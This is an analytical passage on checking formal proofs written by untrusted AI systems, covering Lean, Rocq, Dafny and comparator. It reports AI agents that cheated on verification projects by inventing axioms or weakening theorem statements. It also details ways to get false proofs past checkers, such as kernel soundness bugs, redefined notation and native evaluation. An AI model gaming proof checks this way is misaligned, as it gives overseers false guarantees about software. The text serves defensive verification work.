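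### The argument for accepting proofs from an untrusted AI

Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. In December 2025, Kleppmann called it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, because a checker is a small, verified program.

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Tegmark and Omohundro, argues that people could rely on an AI system they do not understand if it had to supply proofs that a simple program can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a framework that combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model of that world.

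Dickson's objection is much weaker against proofs about code. A compiled program already consists of symbols, and the "world" it needs is mostly a processor, which often has a precise description. The objection still applies where the program's behavior depends on real hardware. Spectre leaks data from programs with proven bounds checks, and seL4 had a bug because its proof made a false assumption about cache operations.

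The argument also assumes that the checker has no flaw a proof's author could exploit. This mattered little when people wrote the proofs, because someone trying to write a valid proof is unlikely to hit a rare bug in the checker. An AI system that tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to hit one. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, accordingly puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive.

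So far this is a precaution. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), an account by a Lean developer, reports no case of an AI agent exploiting a bug in Lean without being asked to. The agents that cheated on Curve25519-dalek and CertiCoq invented axioms or weakened statements, which a recipient can detect without finding any flaw in the checker.

### What the recipient has to do

| Task | What can go wrong without it | Known cost |
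|---|---|---|
| Match the verified program to the installed one | The proof is about different code | A file comparison, if an exact rebuild is possible |
| Rerun the checker | The proof is incomplete or invalid | 81 minutes on 24 cores for xv6 |
| List the axioms | The proof depends on a false assumption | One command in Lean, a search of the source in Verus |
| Read the specification and the machine model | The theorem guarantees less than it seems to | About 2,800 lines for SymCrypt, 26,000 for xv6 or Signal |

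If a proof is about a binary, the recipient compares the bytes in the theorem with the bytes of the installed file. If the supplier distributes only source code, the recipient has to rebuild the program with the same compiler and settings. Even then the files may differ for trivial reasons, such as a date that the compiler stored in the program. A proof about source code doesn't require this comparison, but the recipient then has to trust the compiler.

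Checking that a proof covers the software people run is easy in principle, but most of the large proofs of 2026 would fail this check. The binaries that Anthropic and Theorem verified contain a fuzz harness and memory-error detection, so no user has them installed. DeepMind verified a command-line program rather than the Signal app that people have on their phones. The xv6 proof is the exception, because its theorem covers the exact bytes that the computer boots from.

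Rerunning the checker takes computing time but little human attention. Each proof in the 123-library project reportedly takes Rocq between 30 minutes and several hours of processor time. At three hours each, all 239 would take about 700 processor-hours, or 30 hours on a 24-core machine. Checking Necula and Lee's packet filters took only milliseconds, but even 700 processor-hours is very little compared with the work of finding the proofs.

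The figures are similar for the largest AI-written proofs in mathematics. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks on a proof with 175,187 Lean modules. Sutherland ran them with Claude Code on the day of the announcement, so a single outsider could test the proof within hours. Nanoda, a checker independent of Lean's own kernel, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Replaying every module through Lean's kernel took longer, and two further checks were still running that evening.

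Langley warns that checking complicated proofs can take vast amounts of memory, and one file in the liblzma proof needed up to 20 GB.

Reading takes the most human time. At 200 lines an hour, which is fast for formal definitions, the trusted part of the Signal proof would take 130 hours to read, or more than three working weeks. The SymCrypt definitions would take about 14 hours. But recipients can share some of this work. About 21,000 of the lines behind the xv6 theorem belong to the official RISC-V model, and once experts have reviewed that model, people checking other proofs that use it can rely on their review.

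### Axioms and hypotheses in a verified RISC-V machine

*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) shows what the last two tasks in the table involve. SP1 Hypercube, from Succinct Labs, runs RISC-V programs and produces cryptographic evidence that each program ran correctly, so others don't have to rerun it. In October 2025, Succinct announced Lean proofs for 62 RISC-V instructions. Gunton went through the published proofs and listed everything they assume.

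The proofs use four axioms of their own. One states that an optional feature for communicating with a host computer is off, and another that SP1's own memory protection is off. The other two state that a check of memory permissions always succeeds. Gunton considers these two true, but the developers asserted them without proof because Lean could not work through the loop in the official model.

The more important assumptions were in the theorems themselves. A theorem's hypotheses, the conditions that must hold for it to apply, do not appear in a list of axioms. The theorem about the jump instruction JALR applies only if the sum that gives the target address is a multiple of 4.

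RISC-V requires the processor to clear the lowest bit of that sum before it jumps. If the sum is 1,001, the program should continue at address 1,000. SP1 left out this step, so it kept 1,001, found that this is not a multiple of 4, and could not produce evidence for a legal jump. The hypothesis excludes this case, so the theorem is true despite the bug. A comment in the proof described the hypothesis as something the developers could prove in a newer version.

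The standard RISC-V test suite exposed the bug when SP1 failed two of 64 tests, one of them for JALR. The bug may matter little in practice, because compilers almost never produce such jumps. But a recipient who had only rerun Lean and listed the axioms would have missed the gap. The hypothesis is one line long and easy to find, but a reader has to know how JALR should work to see why it matters.

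### What the recipient trusts in each family of tools

The tools also differ in how much software the recipient has to trust when repeating the check.

| | Lean and Rocq | Dafny, Verus and F* |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient reruns | A small kernel on a finished proof | The translation into formulas and the solver |
| What must be right about the logic | The kernel | The translation and the solver |
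| How to find unproved claims | Ask the tool for a list of axioms | Search the source for every permitted form |
| Common practical problem | High memory use | The solver runs out of time |

If a solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, the verifier accepts a false claim. The opposite mistake is only a nuisance, because the verifier rejects correct code. The translation of the program into formulas can also be wrong. If it omits the requirement that a sum fit in 64 bits, the solver can correctly prove every formula and the program can still overflow.

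Solvers do have such bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a solver that developers use to verify programs for zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true). TBTL's engineers found and fixed the bug while testing their own verifier. It was in a specialised part of cvc5, so it is not direct evidence about Z3, the solver used for HACL*'s proofs.

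Rerunning a solver is also less predictable. Langley writes that it is easy to give F* a problem that keeps its solver busy for hours, with no sign of whether it will ever finish. A recipient whose check times out cannot tell whether the proof is wrong or the solver's search happened to take too long.

Lean can lose its advantage when a proof uses native evaluation, the method behind the `native_decide` command, which runs a calculation as compiled code. The trusted computing base then includes the compiler and many library functions. Some library functions have two versions, one that defines the function in Lean's logic and a faster one for running programs. If the two versions disagree on even one input, it is possible to derive a contradiction and use it to prove any statement.

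The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside established proof commands but risky when a proof's author can use it freely. Lean's external checkers cannot check steps that use native evaluation because they have no access to the compiler. Some of the SymCrypt proofs rely on compiled procedures in this way, so a recipient cannot fully recheck them with an independent kernel.

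### False proofs that passed the checkers

In July 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for two flaws in the kernel within a week. Either flaw would have let someone prove any statement at all.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain small programs that run while Lean processes it, and a hostile one could use the bug to trick the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), this worked only if the hostile program ran in the same process as the kernel, where such programs already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug therefore created no new danger for recipients who ran the kernel in a separate process.

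The second, worse flaw was that Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain nested data types. As a result, Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published on 25 July. The conjecture states that you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that nanoda accepted the disproof too.

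Nanoda did not have the same bug, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Kumar's proof exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. A second checker gives excellent protection against accidents, but against an attacker it only adds the work of finding another bug. If two checkers have unrelated flaws, each of which an honest proof triggers once in a million times, an honest mistake will pass both about once in a trillion times. But an attacker who knows both flaws can write a single proof that exploits them together and passes every time.

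Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the false proof on 28 July, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The flaw did not make honest proofs wrong, but recipients had to run them again with the corrected kernel to be sure. This is a practical reason to publish whole proofs, not just the news that a checker once accepted them.

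Machine Logic points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which checked the seL4 proofs. These bugs weaken Kleppmann's "virtually impossible", at least for the checkers most people used at the time. But they are much rarer than errors in specifications, and nobody has shown that one made a false claim about real software look true.

A false proof can also look convincing without any bug in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem that exploits a flaw in a function that cuts pieces out of strings. Listing the axioms reveals the trick, but a recipient who looks only at the check marks would be fooled.

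### Comparator and independent checkers

The Lean Language Reference describes four levels of checking, each of which catches something the previous one misses.

1. The blue check marks show that the kernel accepted a theorem, but they appear even if an earlier lemma has no proof.
2. The command `#print axioms` exposes unproved lemmas and invented axioms. An ordinary Lean theorem should list at most three standard ones.
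3. The tool lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches programs that slipped in a theorem without a check.
4. The tool comparator also protects against an author who changes what the statement means.

The last kind of attack is possible because Lean lets authors define their own notation. Suppose a theorem states that a program reads position `i` only if `i < n`. If the author has redefined `<` to be true for any two numbers, the theorem looks like a bounds check but guarantees nothing, and the kernel would still be right to accept it.

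To use comparator, the recipient writes the expected statement in a separate file called the challenge. Comparator builds the author's proof inside a sandbox, which keeps any hostile programs away from the rest of the computer, then exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it runs this data through the kernel, checks that the theorem matches the challenge, and rejects any axiom the recipient has not permitted.

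The recipient still has to trust the sandbox and, according to Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, the operating system and the hardware. The documentation also mentions a vulnerability in the sandboxing tool that needed an extra safeguard. Comparator did not protect against the flaw behind the Collatz proof when it used only Lean's own kernel, but it can now use additional kernels.

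The challenge file needs the most care because comparator assumes that it is right. A Lean user in the Zulip Chat Archive calls generating the file automatically from an AI's work "an easy trap". The file can be a few lines long for a theorem about Fermat's equation, but for Signal it would have to define the attacker, the four guarantees and the Arm processor. Even with comparator, someone would still have to review the 26,000 lines.

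A checker with its own correctness proof is a better defence against kernel bugs. After the bugs of July, Breitner wrote one called con-leche. Its proof shows that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, which also addresses doubts about Lean's logic. That correctness proof needs checking too, but many experts can examine this one proof, and their checking benefits everyone who uses con-leche. Lean's developers also run a public collection of checkers, which had 36 entries by December.

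The Riemann proof shows how these defences work together. Lean's kernel, nanoda and con-leche all accepted it, as did lean4lean, another separately written checker, so a false proof would have had to get past all four. Con-leche also confirmed that the five main theorems matched the challenge file, and these theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland compared 8,322 files of the mathematical library byte for byte with the official copies, in case someone had altered a definition.

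No proof about software has had this much public scrutiny. DeepMind's Signal proofs are in Lean, so outsiders could use the same tools on them. The proofs for the 123 libraries are in Rocq, which has fewer independent checkers. One possible remedy is to translate them into Lean, as an AI agent did with the xv6 proof, because a bug in Rocq's proof-checking kernel is unlikely to exist in Lean's too. But someone has to confirm that the translated definitions mean the same thing as the originals. The xv6 researchers found a bug in the tool that translates the processor model into Lean.

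### Is a bug report easier to check than a proof?

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles accepts that nobody needs to review the proofs themselves, but objects to everything else a recipient has to rely on, including the definitions, the models and the proof tools. Keles is fairly confident that a reported bug exists, because a person can understand and review the report, but has no such confidence in a system announced as formally verified, because a proof makes a claim about all inputs and one mistake in a definition can ruin it.

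Keles is right about this asymmetry. Anyone with the decoder and a memory-error detector can confirm the FFmpeg bug in seconds by running the 83-byte file that triggers the crash. There is no comparably quick check for the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal theorems. A false certificate can also persuade people to stop looking for bugs that are still there, whereas a false bug report wastes a developer's afternoon.

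A bug report can't show that FFmpeg has no more memory errors, so the fair comparison for a proof is with other evidence that bugs are absent, such as an expert audit or a fuzzing campaign that ran a faulty line five million times without triggering the bug. That evidence is also hard to verify. A recipient can't rerun an auditor's judgement, and fuzzing leaves open every input it did not try. A proof certificate at least lists its assumptions, so reviewers know where to look.

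Bug reports can also test certificates. Suppose a theorem rules out crashes in a binary for all inputs under 64 MiB, and someone finds a 2 KB file that crashes it. Anyone can run the file, and if the crash is real, something in the trusted computing base must be wrong. The JALR test worked in nearly this way, except that it exposed a hypothesis instead of a false theorem. Keles's preferred kind of evidence therefore makes certificates easier to trust, if the theorem is precise enough for a single run to contradict it. Crash freedom meets this condition, but secrecy is harder to test this way because a leak may leave no visible trace.

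Keles mentions making the trusted part smaller as one remedy. Proofs about binaries do this by removing the compiler and the definitions of many programming languages from it. Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, since the models of the processor and of a Linux process remain. That may be too pessimistic for simple properties, because hundreds of programs can share those two models, and testing the models thoroughly once would support hundreds of theorems. Sharing helps much less for a property such as forward secrecy, where most of the difficulty is in definitions written for one protocol.

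The most worrying part of Keles's case is the guess that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand. The number of qualified reviewers has not grown to match. By contrast, the researchers who spent years on seL4 or CompCert had reputations to lose, other experts reviewed their work, and people built further systems on it.

Mathematicians already face this problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% of them, or roughly 325, come with Lean code that anyone can download and check. The post explains which tests AI-generated Lean code needs before "checked in Lean" means much, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on these papers.
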